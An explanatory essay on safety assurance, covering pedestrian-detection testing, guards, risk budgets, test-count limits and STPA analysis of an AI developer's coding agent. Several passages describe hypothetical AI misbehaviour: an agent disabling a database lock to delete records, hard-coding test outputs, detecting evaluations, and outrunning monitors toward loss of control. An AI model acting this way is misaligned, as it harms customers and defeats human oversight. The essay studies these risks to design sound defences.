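In the verification results for all distances, the full component missed about 3.8 per cent of the images of the road worker and 0.13 per cent of those of the only woman. If a tenth of the pedestrians on a road look like him and the rest like her, M is about 0.5 per cent. Beside a construction site, where the proportions might be reversed, M for the same component is about 3.5 per cent.

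This is the best argument for a bounded operating domain. It gives engineers some basis for choosing the shares, which they lack for a general-purpose model. But the sum leaves out any group that nobody thought of. Simulators make such omissions more likely, because an object appears only if somebody adds it. The only non-pedestrian objects in SMIRK's simulated world were a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder, so we can't use its results to estimate how often it would brake for a deer. Even in a well-sampled domain, verifying a requirement that failures be very rare would take more testing than anybody could carry out.

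### What standards have added

Borg and colleagues worked with a draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise in cars even when every part works as designed, for example because a camera can't see well enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the finished standard in 2022. In 2024 it added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. That year, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that covers AI in safety functions across industries and imposes no requirements. A more detailed successor to the report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2025.

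The technical report sorts AI technologies by how far engineers can assure them. Existing safety standards are enough for some technologies. Others need extra methods to cover what the standards can't, and for the rest no adequate set of methods is known. The report separately classifies how a system uses the AI, from making safety decisions automatically to having no influence on safety. Engineers can use the two classifications together to decide whether a requirement should apply to the learned component at all.

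*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that practice is uneven. Safety-critical industries used formal frameworks, including work on ISO/PAS 8800 that extends data management into the assurance of AI in cars. Business services companies relied on looser habits, such as checking one model's answers against another's. One practitioner wanted every evaluation to check whether an AI agent had cheated by hard-coding the expected test outputs. The York method hides verification data from developers for a similar reason, and a company using a coding agent would have to hide it from the agent as well.

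Despite the newer guidance, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still describe gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI systems and that of conventional safety-critical systems. They suggest that combining extensions to existing methods may help reduce these gaps.

### Putting the critical requirement on a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", which would require making the learned component itself trustworthy. They propose treating the component as an untrusted black box and using a guard to check it from outside while it runs. The critical requirement then applies to the guard, which can be conventional software that engineers fully understand.

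A guard can be simple because it only has to detect when the system is about to become unsafe, not do the system's job well. Bloomfield and Rushby call the safe region of operation a viability domain, and note that a few approximate, external measurements are often enough to tell whether a system is inside it. Similarly, a vet can monitor an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and heart rate without tracking every organ.

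For a car, part of the boundary comes from the distance it needs to stop, D:

D = vt + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared (invented figures), a car travelling at 16 metres per second needs 24 metres to stop. The requirement on the guard might be "The car shall always be able to stop before it reaches any obstacle". Engineers can verify the calculation completely. The requirement also covers the drive in which SMIRK hit the runner, who started only 20 metres away, because the car would have had to slow down earlier wherever somebody might appear at that distance.

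*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires a guard both to detect the boundary of the permitted region and to have an effective recovery action that brings the system back inside. Shutting down is a good recovery action for a nuclear reactor, because an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. But unnecessary hard braking on a road can kill people, so a vehicle's guard can't brake for everything the radar detects and has to identify the object.

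### When the guard needs machine learning too

Radar can measure an object's distance and closing speed without machine learning, but telling a child from a traffic cone takes a camera and, in practice, a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that any system that interacts with the world needs a model of its surroundings to work out what to do. In a self-driving car, a learned perception system builds that model, and they hold that engineers cannot assure its accuracy. A guard that uses the same model will miss the same pedestrians as the car.

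SMIRK's familiarity check, a guard that is itself a learned component, needed its own training data, threshold and tests. It was so unreliable at close range that Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, concede that many guards depend on machine learning to perceive their surroundings, so engineers need to assure some learned components as well as guard them. They look for ways to reduce the trust placed in those components, such as combining different kinds of perception or dividing the operating domain into very small ones. They also explore predictive processing, in which a system uses its model of the world to predict what its sensors will report next and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error is at least a sign that the model may be unsound.

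*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives an example that confines machine learning to a sensor and keeps it out of the guards, because learned guards might be impossible to verify. Engineers can then prove that the guard makes the right decision for any given reading, and concentrate their testing on whether the readings are right. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby also allow AI-based checkers, if these differ from the system they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. Showing that a checker is more reliable takes test data, measured error rates and independent verification, so engineers need the York method again. A guard reduces how much of the system needs that method, sometimes greatly, but some part often still does.

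The coding agent has guards of both kinds. The one that enforces permissions only has to check which account made a request and what the request would change, which conventional software does well. The monitor has to assess whether a change is harmful, which requires understanding code, so the obvious way to build it is with another language model. However, Bloomfield and Rushby note that traditional software can check some solutions that only AI can produce. For example, a short program can confirm that a timetable has no clashes even if it could not have produced the timetable.

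### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes the strictest form of this kind of checking. A developer would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier then establishes, with certainty or with a stated probability, that the system will satisfy the specification in the world that the model describes.

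The proposal is attractive because it allows the AI system to be as complicated and opaque as its developer likes. If the system has to supply a proof with each plan, a small conventional program can check the proof without perception or judgement, and a faulty or even deceptive plan would fail the check. Every decision by this guard would rest on mathematics, with all the uncertainty moved into the world model and the specification.

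How much such a guarantee is worth depends on those two. Suppose that the verifier shows the chance of harm to be at most ε, provided that the model and specification are adequate, and that the chance of their being inadequate is δ. Then the overall chance of harm satisfies

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred (invented figures), the engineer can claim only about one in a hundred, and a better proof would make almost no difference.

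Bloomfield and Rushby's main objection concerns the work that would reduce δ. In their paper on where AI assurance might go wrong, they count the proposal as an exception to the weak assurance they found elsewhere, but say that it covers only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the result. It omits hazard analysis, requirements validation and the safety case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. They allow that these steps may be implicit. A developer could also analyse the hazards before writing the specification, but the proposal doesn't supply a process for doing so.

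A second objection is that proofs about learned components tend to cover the wrong properties. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by less than 0.06. Such a proof shows little about how well the network works in rain. However, formal methods do work when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. The same guidance describes a neural network that gives drones steering advice to prevent collisions. Engineers used automated reasoning tools to show that it never gives inconsistent alerts within a region. This result covers a narrow function, though, and the network gets its information about traffic from other equipment.

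The specification has the same problem as "detect pedestrians". A developer could state formally that the coding agent never writes to a live database, and a verifier could use that statement, but "causes no serious harm to customers" can't be stated formally. A supporter can answer that a guarantee against some harms is better than none, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee against all of them.

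*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to the objection that these requirements are too demanding. It argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet high standards, so the standards for AI should be at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that their systems are safe. This is a strong argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that anyone can meet it. The paper claims only that its lines of research could plausibly provide such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive.

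The proposal is still a research agenda. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research, has backed it through its Safeguarded AI programme. In the June 2025 revision of their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby described guaranteed safe AI as "speculative". For a general-purpose model acting in the open world, a developer would first need a world model good enough to make δ small, and no engineering standard explains how to build one.

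## Dividing a tolerable risk among the layers

Nobody worked out how many deaths SMIRK's 93 per cent threshold would allow. Risk analysts start by setting a numerical acceptance criterion, usually the highest tolerable frequency of a given harm. They then estimate how often the system will need protection, calculate how often that protection may fail, and give each layer a share of that allowance as its requirement.

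They argue that only numbers can show whether the layers are enough. A qualitative review may establish that three layers protect against a hazard, but three poor layers can let through more harm than one good one. With a numerical target, engineers can also stop adding provisions once the estimated frequency of harm falls below it. The IAEA's objective trees have no such stopping rule.

### From a yearly limit to a requirement

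Chemical engineers developed layers of protection analysis (LOPA) for this purpose in the 1990s. It is more precise than a hazard review in words and quicker than a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through every combination of failures that could produce it. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, lists the layers between them, and gives each layer a probability of failure on demand. The expected frequency of harm, f, is then:

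f = λ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here λ is the number of times a year the cause occurs, and each p is the probability that one layer fails when the cause occurs.

For the pressure vessel, the cause might be a failure of the ordinary pressure control and the consequence a burst. Suppose the control fails once in five years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred (invented figures). The vessel would then burst 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. If the company tolerates only one burst in a million years, an automatic shutdown system has to make up the difference:

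p ≤ 0.000001 / 0.0002 = 0.005

The requirement becomes "The shutdown system shall fail on no more than 1 in 200 demands". A reader can trace this limit back to the objective.

Analysts may count a layer only if it is independent of the cause and of the other layers, and if somebody can check how well it performs. For example, an alarm that reads the same faulty sensor as the pressure control does not count.

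Engineers often express the result as a safety integrity level. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four of them:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

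The shutdown system needs level 2. A higher level also brings stricter rules on how engineers develop and check the equipment. These bands apply to functions that the plant needs at most once a year. For functions it needs more often, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

### A budget for the coding agent

Multiplying probabilities for the coding agent requires a specific scenario. Suppose the agent writes a clean-up program that would delete customers' records, and tries to switch off the live database's lock against deletion so that the program will run. Customers lose their records only if all three of the company's layers fail: the permissions let the agent remove the lock, the monitor misses what the agent is doing, and the engineer approves the program.

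Say that this happens 10 times a year and that the company tolerates 0.001 losses a year, or one in a thousand years. The layers together may then fail on 0.001 / 10 = 0.0001 of demands. The company might divide that allowance as follows (all the figures are invented):

| Layer | Highest tolerable probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Human review | 0.1 |
| Automated monitoring | 0.05 |
| Restricted permissions | 0.02 |

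The product is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, so the design just meets the target if the layers fail independently. However, a shared cause that disabled all three layers on one demand in a thousand would by itself produce ten times the tolerable harm.

None of these layers alone does better than the band for level 1, and human review is at the very bottom of that band. Together they reach the border between levels 3 and 4. This makes layering appealing to developers whose individual safeguards are mediocre, but an engineer might distrust a result, obtained by multiplication, that is so much better than any single safeguard the company has built.

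The budget makes trade-offs explicit. If tired engineers turn out to miss 20 per cent of harmful programs instead of 10, the company can get back to its target by halving the monitor's miss rate. It could also give the agent fewer risky tasks, so that the problem arises five times a year instead of ten.

The calculation also shows which scenarios have too few layers. If the database has no lock, restricted permissions don't stop an approved program from deleting the records. With the other figures unchanged, customers would lose records 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 times a year, fifty times the limit. If the limit of 0.001 covers all serious harm from the agent, it must be divided among the scenarios.

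### Who decides how much harm is tolerable

LOPA cannot supply the tolerable frequency, which in established industries often comes from a regulator. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries that use two limits require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

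Bloomfield and Rushby describe such choices as social and political. People tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from trains or aircraft, and they cite one judgement that the tolerable risk from autonomous vehicles is a hundredth of that from human drivers. An engineer can derive a braking requirement from that figure but cannot use engineering to show that it should be a hundredth rather than a tenth.

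For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a threshold might cap, in percentage points, the increase in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage. A company that fixes the threshold in advance can't decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate. It can also use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so spend its safety budget consistently. But a fixed threshold gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

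They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set these thresholds, and encourage companies to experiment with them in the meantime. In 2024 they thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to base model release decisions on. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds in their if-then commitments, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

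In practice, the companies have set their own criteria. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) noted in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that each developer chose its own threshold because there was no universal standard for acceptable risk. The European Union has since kept this arrangement. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Under Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer specifies its acceptance criteria, determines whether the model's risks meet them, and decides whether to go ahead. Developers may also show compliance by other means, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A chemical company may also set its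 own criteria and do its own analysis, but it usually has much better failure data.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's Senate Bill 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets numerical thresholds for severity, but "plausibly" leaves the likelihood open.

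Many developers use marginal risk instead, meaning the extra risk compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. Risk can also build up if the baseline moves with each release. If a company accepts each new model as long as it adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk from the last one, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6 without breaking the rule. A budget of 0.001 harmful events a year stays the same however many models the company releases.

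### Putting numbers on the risk from an AI system

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe an arrangement closer to nuclear licensing. A regulator sets the risk tolerance beforehand. The developer estimates the likelihood and severity of harms from its system, independent experts audit the estimate, and the regulator compares it with the tolerance. Touzet and colleagues present this as one option and leave policymakers to choose the institutions and the tolerance level.

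The developer's part is risk modelling. Analysts build scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each step. If they use ranges instead of single values, a computer can draw from those ranges thousands of times to show how uncertain the final figure is. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates because most only measure what a model can do. A score on a hacking test is just a starting input to the calculation, since the harm also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how good the defences are.

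*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts a method that became prominent during the Apollo space programme. For the likelihood of a misuse scenario, it multiplies three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". If a model has a 50 per cent chance of possessing some dangerous capability, a 2 per cent chance of misuse if it does, and a 10 per cent chance of harm if somebody misuses it, the probabilities multiply to 0.001 (these figures are also invented). Each probability after the first applies only if the preceding event has occurred, so the events need not be independent. But somebody must estimate how likely harm is once misuse has occurred, and there may be no data for this. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands of likelihood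 and severity instead of exact values. Assessors supply the estimates, and a company or regulator must compare them with a limit to settle a decision.

Murray, one of Touzet's co-authors, tried to connect test scores to probabilities in another 2025 study. As Touzet and colleagues report, he showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. He then asked how likely attackers would be to complete a given step of an attack if they had a model that good. The answers provide the probabilities needed for a risk model, but they are still expert opinion.

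Murray and Papadatos also contributed to the paper by Jackson and colleagues, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts and describes weaknesses in current risk modelling. The European code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is. Most current models assume, usually without justification, that their parameters are independent. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45. Some relationships are easy to guess. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, which makes several steps of an attack easier at once. These criticisms are somewhat more credible because they come partly from people who developed the methods.

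### How many trials a number needs

A company that has given its monitor a limit of 0.05 must still show that the monitor meets it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Being 95 per cent confident in an assessment means expecting such assessments to be wrong one time in twenty.

If a layer fails on a fraction p of demands, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, engineers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

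(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives roughly n ≥ 3 / p

For the coding agent, this means:

| What the company tests | Limit on failures | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 0.1 | 29 |
| Automated monitoring | 0.05 | 59 |
| Restricted permissions | 0.02 | 149 |
| All three layers together | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

The three separate tests take 237 trials, less than a hundredth of the number needed to test the whole stack. That count is slightly too low, because three claims that are each 95 per cent certain leave up to a 15 per cent chance that at least one is false. Requiring 95 per cent confidence that all three are true raises the total to about 320, still a small fraction of the whole-stack figure.

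A single failure also lengthens the test to about 4.7 / p trials. So a layer has to be much better than its limit to be likely to pass. A monitor that really misses 1 per cent of harmful actions would get through 59 trials without a miss only about 55 per cent of the time.

The company can run fewer trials only if it can assume that the layers fail independently. Otherwise, it would have to test the engineers on 29 programs that had already got past the permissions and the monitor, since those programs might be unusually deceptive. If the permissions and the monitor fail exactly as often as the budget allows, only one attempt in a thousand gets past both. The company would then have to make about 29,000 attempts to collect the 29 programs, which is nearly as many as the 30,000 trials it hoped to avoid.

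More demanding targets quickly become impossible to verify by testing. Demonstrating the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at such levels. Some engineers had hoped to reach these levels by having separate teams write versions of the same program, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that assumption problematic and argued that no experiment could justify it for such low failure rates.

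*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work on the same difficulty, the limits of what can be established about software that needs extremely high dependability. It also notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating level 4 software but recognises elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

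Aircraft makers can't test their software for 340,000 years either, but they have other evidence, such as a detailed understanding of how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers have to rely on black-box methods for learned components, such as random testing and simulated attacks, and that these methods give very low confidence.

### When the trials stop being representative

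The 3 / p rule assumes that the trials resemble the demands the system will face and that the system doesn't change. The coding agent produces only ten real demands a year, so 30,000 would take 3,000 years. The company therefore has to write its own harmful programs for the trials, and these may not resemble the agent's.

Attackers make the resemblance worse because they learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing, fraudulent messages meant to trick people into revealing passwords. An attacker uses the first hundred failures to design the next attempt, so if an analyst estimates the detector's chance of failure from those hundred, treating each message as a separate draw from the same population, the estimate will be too low. Suppose that one message in 10,000 gets through. An attacker who finds it can send it again, and the detector's chance of failure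 on the next demand is then close to 1, not 0.0001. The number of demands also rises, because people attack more often once attacks work.

An AI agent might cause a similar problem without any outside attacker. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, running more trials will not make them representative.

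When the company replaces the model inside its agent, it changes both the harmful programs that the agent writes and the explanations that the engineers read, so nobody knows how far the old trials apply to the new agent. A company that updated its agent every month would have to run about 1,000 trials a day to repeat the full test each time. It also can't assume that a newer model will be easier to oversee, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in its GPT-6 Astra model.

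### What analysts can do with fewer trials

Analysts who favour numbers know all this, and have several replies. The most cautious is to claim only an upper bound on the combined failure rate. Customers lose their records only if all three layers fail, so even if the layers are completely dependent, the combined rate can't be higher than that of the best layer, which is 0.02. That limits losses to 0.2 a year, but this is still 200 times what the company can tolerate, so the bound isn't much use here. The gap between 0.2 and the tolerable 0.001 shows how much of the safety claim depends on the layers failing independently.

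The experts at the workshop suggested that many AI risk models may give lower bounds on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Jackson and colleagues consider such figures useful for comparing safeguards or finding the most dangerous scenario. The figures are less suited to showing that the risk is below a limit, since any scenario the analysts left out would add to the total.

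Where there are no data, analysts ask experts. In a Delphi study, for example, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own, which reduces the influence of forceful personalities. But very few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons, and even they struggle to give informed estimates without some data. Researchers have tried using language models to simulate the experts, which is much cheaper. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity, because the model making the estimates is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

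It is also hard to find out whether the experts are right. Analysts can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Analysts can still vary the inputs to see which ones matter, or build several models on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the yearly damage but all rank the same safeguard first, a company still has a good reason to install it.

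Bayesian analysts combine prior judgement with whatever trials they have. Suppose an engineer has a degree of doubt D that the coding agent's layers are good enough. After a series of trials with no failures, the doubt becomes:

D′ = D × b / (D × b + (1 − D) × g)

Here b is the chance that bad layers would pass all the trials, and g is the chance that good ones would. Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent sure that the layers meet their combined limit of 0.0001, and thinks that if they don't, they fail on 0.01 of demands. Bad layers would almost certainly fail at least once in 500 trials, so 500 trials without a failure would reduce the engineer's doubt from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. This seems to avoid most of the 30,000 trials.

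However, the result depends on the failure rate that the engineer assumes for bad layers. If they would fail on 0.001 of demands, they would pass 500 trials about 60 per cent of the time, and the same evidence would reduce the doubt only to 6.6 per cent. A conservative prior gives weight to this second possibility, because such layers would fail ten times as often as the target allows and still usually pass the test. Using that prior is more honest, but it requires most of the trials that the engineer had hoped to avoid.

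Even industries with long records of failures don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them also set requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the danger is. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. In SUBSAFE, the programme that certifies its submarines against flooding, the United States Navy doesn't even accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence from observation, measurement or tests. Touzet and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for the worst harms from AI, but acknowledge that current models are too opaque to provide them. For the coding agent, the company could at least require that the live database block any mass deletion without keys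 from two engineers, which its staff can check without knowing how often the agent will attempt one.

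## Deriving limits on control instead of layers

The methods described so far are mostly for finding ways that equipment, software or people might fail. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen without any failure. Every part of a system can work as designed, and people can still be harmed by how the parts interact. In her view, safety is a problem of control, and an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits. Engineers should therefore write requirements that specify who or what gives each command, when, and based on what information.

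Suppose the coding agent's monitor no longer checks each action in advance, but reads the log after each session ends and must raise any warning within 30 minutes. An engineer must review each finished change within 10 minutes. The agent makes a change that looks harmless, although the log shows that it skipped the test that would have revealed a fault. The engineer approves the change after 10 minutes. The monitor's correct warning arrives 20 minutes later, when customers are already using the faulty program. The monitor and the engineer both met their requirements, and the system had two layers, but neither could have stopped this change. The system also needed a requirement linking the two layers, that no change may go live until the monitor has reported.

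### How the analysis works

Leveson has been developing systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding safety requirements, since 2004. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) uses train doors as one of its test systems. They are simple enough to illustrate each step of STPA, here with invented hazards and commands.

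Analysts start with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. For the train, the loss is the death or injury of a passenger. Losses can also be non-physical. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), a proposal for checking the ethics of AI systems, includes the loss of fairness or reputation.

Analysts next identify the hazards, in the same sense as for the pressure vessel. One is that the doors are open while the train is moving, and another is that passengers cannot get out in an emergency. Analysts negate each hazard to get a constraint, such as "The doors must not be open while the train is moving". They can add a second constraint in case the first is violated, for example that the train must detect an open door and brake.

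The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. The door controller is a computer that receives signals about the doors, the train's position and any emergency, and commands a motor that moves the doors. A controller can also be a person, a team or a regulator. Every controller has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, and will act badly if that picture is wrong.

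For every command, the analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard. They look for four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example for the command "open the doors" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The doors stay shut when a stationary train is on fire |
| The controller gives the command when it is unsafe | The doors open between stations at full speed |
| The controller gives the command too early, too late or out of order | The doors open just before the train stops |
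| The controller stops the command too soon or continues it too long | The doors stop halfway and people cannot get out |

The same command is safe at a platform and dangerous on a bridge, so an unsafe control action always includes its circumstances.

The last analytical step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how each hazard could occur. One such hazard is the train doors opening at speed. The controller might have correct information but still open the doors because its program treats any emergency signal as a reason to do so. It might have wrong or late information indicating that the train has stopped. Its command to close might never reach the motor, or might arrive but have no effect because a suitcase is holding the doors apart. Broken parts can contribute to these scenarios, but the first can occur even when every part works as specified.

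Each scenario suggests a requirement. The first leads to "The controller shall ignore a request to open until the train's speed is zero". Engineers can test this requirement and trace it back through the scenario, the command and the hazard to the injured passenger.

### A coding agent inside an AI developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an AI company whose internal coding agent is much like the one in the earlier examples. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

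Their company is a composite, which they reconstructed from legislation and from leading developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and other published documents. They gave it a respectable set of safeguards, including restricted environments for at least some agents, automated monitoring, human review of code and a process for handling incidents. Then they asked whether serious risks would remain.

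The first method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in a description of how people intend a system to work. Carlucci and colleagues compiled this description from the public documents and recorded 21 control relationships, including who acts, on what, and with what feedback in each. They found about 50 places where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents covered monitoring and enforcement at length, so most of the gaps there concerned numbers, such as whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for an agent that works fast. The documents contained much less about who sets the policies that the safeguards enforce.

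Four control actions had nobody named to carry them out: maintaining the policy on what the model can access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarizing it quarterly, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the risk assessments and summaries, as well as the incident reports. Companies must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may well have people who do these jobs, but an outsider who doesn't know who is responsible for a job will struggle to check that anybody does it.

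They also found that a senior safety officer can allow a model into temporary use before a full audit, but no named person has the matching power to withdraw it. Their table does let the same officer restrict the scope of deployment as part of scaling decisions, so the gap is limited to the lack of clear authority to withdraw a model already in use.

### From a hazard to a late stop command

For the STPA itself, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the agent. They listed six losses and eight hazards. The fourth hazard, H-4, shows how the derivation runs:

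| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Losses | The company loses intellectual property, or loses human control over its code or infrastructure |
| Hazard H-4 | The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| First constraint | The safeguards must match or exceed them at all times |
| Second constraint | If the safeguards fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model |
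| Third constraint | If losses follow, the company must halt the model, audit its actions, repair the harm and validate the safeguards before restarting |
| Unsafe control action | The safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output |
| Loss scenarios | The team sees the danger but needs approval to act, or the warning is delayed or lost on its way to the team |

The stop command works in both scenarios, and so might the monitor. The trouble is the time that passes between them. The study leaves this as a finding without a number, but a company could turn it into a requirement. Let d be the time a warning takes to reach the safety team, a the time the team takes to decide, s the time the stop command takes to work, and h the time from the agent's action to the harm. The stop command is useful only if

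d + a + s < h

OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before review. Suppose, using invented figures for the rest, that the team then takes 20 minutes to decide and the stop command takes 1 minute to work, for a total of about 51 minutes. If an agent's changes go live after 15 minutes, a harmful change would go live about 36 minutes before the agent stopped. Even an instant decision would be too late, because the other two steps take about 31 minutes. So the requirement might be "Every change shall wait at least 60 minutes before it goes live". That is easy to test, though engineers will dislike the wait.

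Review may also start late. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews a session after it ends, and that some tasks last a day. A dangerous action in the first hour could then go unreviewed for the rest of the day.

The trace from H-4 is looser than the one for the train doors. A late stop command is more obviously an example of another hazard, H-6, in which the agent works faster than people can detect and intervene, but their table doesn't connect the two. Another analyst would probably have drawn that link. Traceability makes the omission easy to spot but doesn't prevent it.

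They examined seven control actions and listed 22 ways those actions could be unsafe, none of the fourth kind. These led to about 250 loss scenarios, which were too many to be useful, so they grouped them into 35 types. Several involve no broken component. In one, a controller has seen so much good work from the agent that it stops checking. In another, two controllers each assume the other is dealing with the problem.

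### Small adjustments that weaken every safeguard

While STPA starts from commands that someone could give wrongly, the study's third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), starts from normal work. It examines how ordinary variations in several tasks could combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions: developing software with the agent, generating code, integrating it, monitoring, providing infrastructure and setting policy.

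Policy affects the first four of these at once, because the people who set it decide what the agent may do, when the monitor raises an alarm and how thoroughly engineers must review changes. Over several months, they might reasonably grant exceptions to the permissions for an urgent project, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules as the number of changes grows. These decisions all respond to the same pressures, and each one reduces the margin of safety.

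The budget for the coding agent shows how much this could matter. If drift doubles the failure rates of all three layers, the expected losses rise from the tolerable 0.001 a year to:

10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.008 a year

That is eight times the limit, although no single safeguard has become dramatically worse. The layers don't even have to fail together on any particular demand, so a company could confirm that they fail independently and still miss the drift. (Whether AI safeguards also tend to miss the same attacks is a matter for measurement.)

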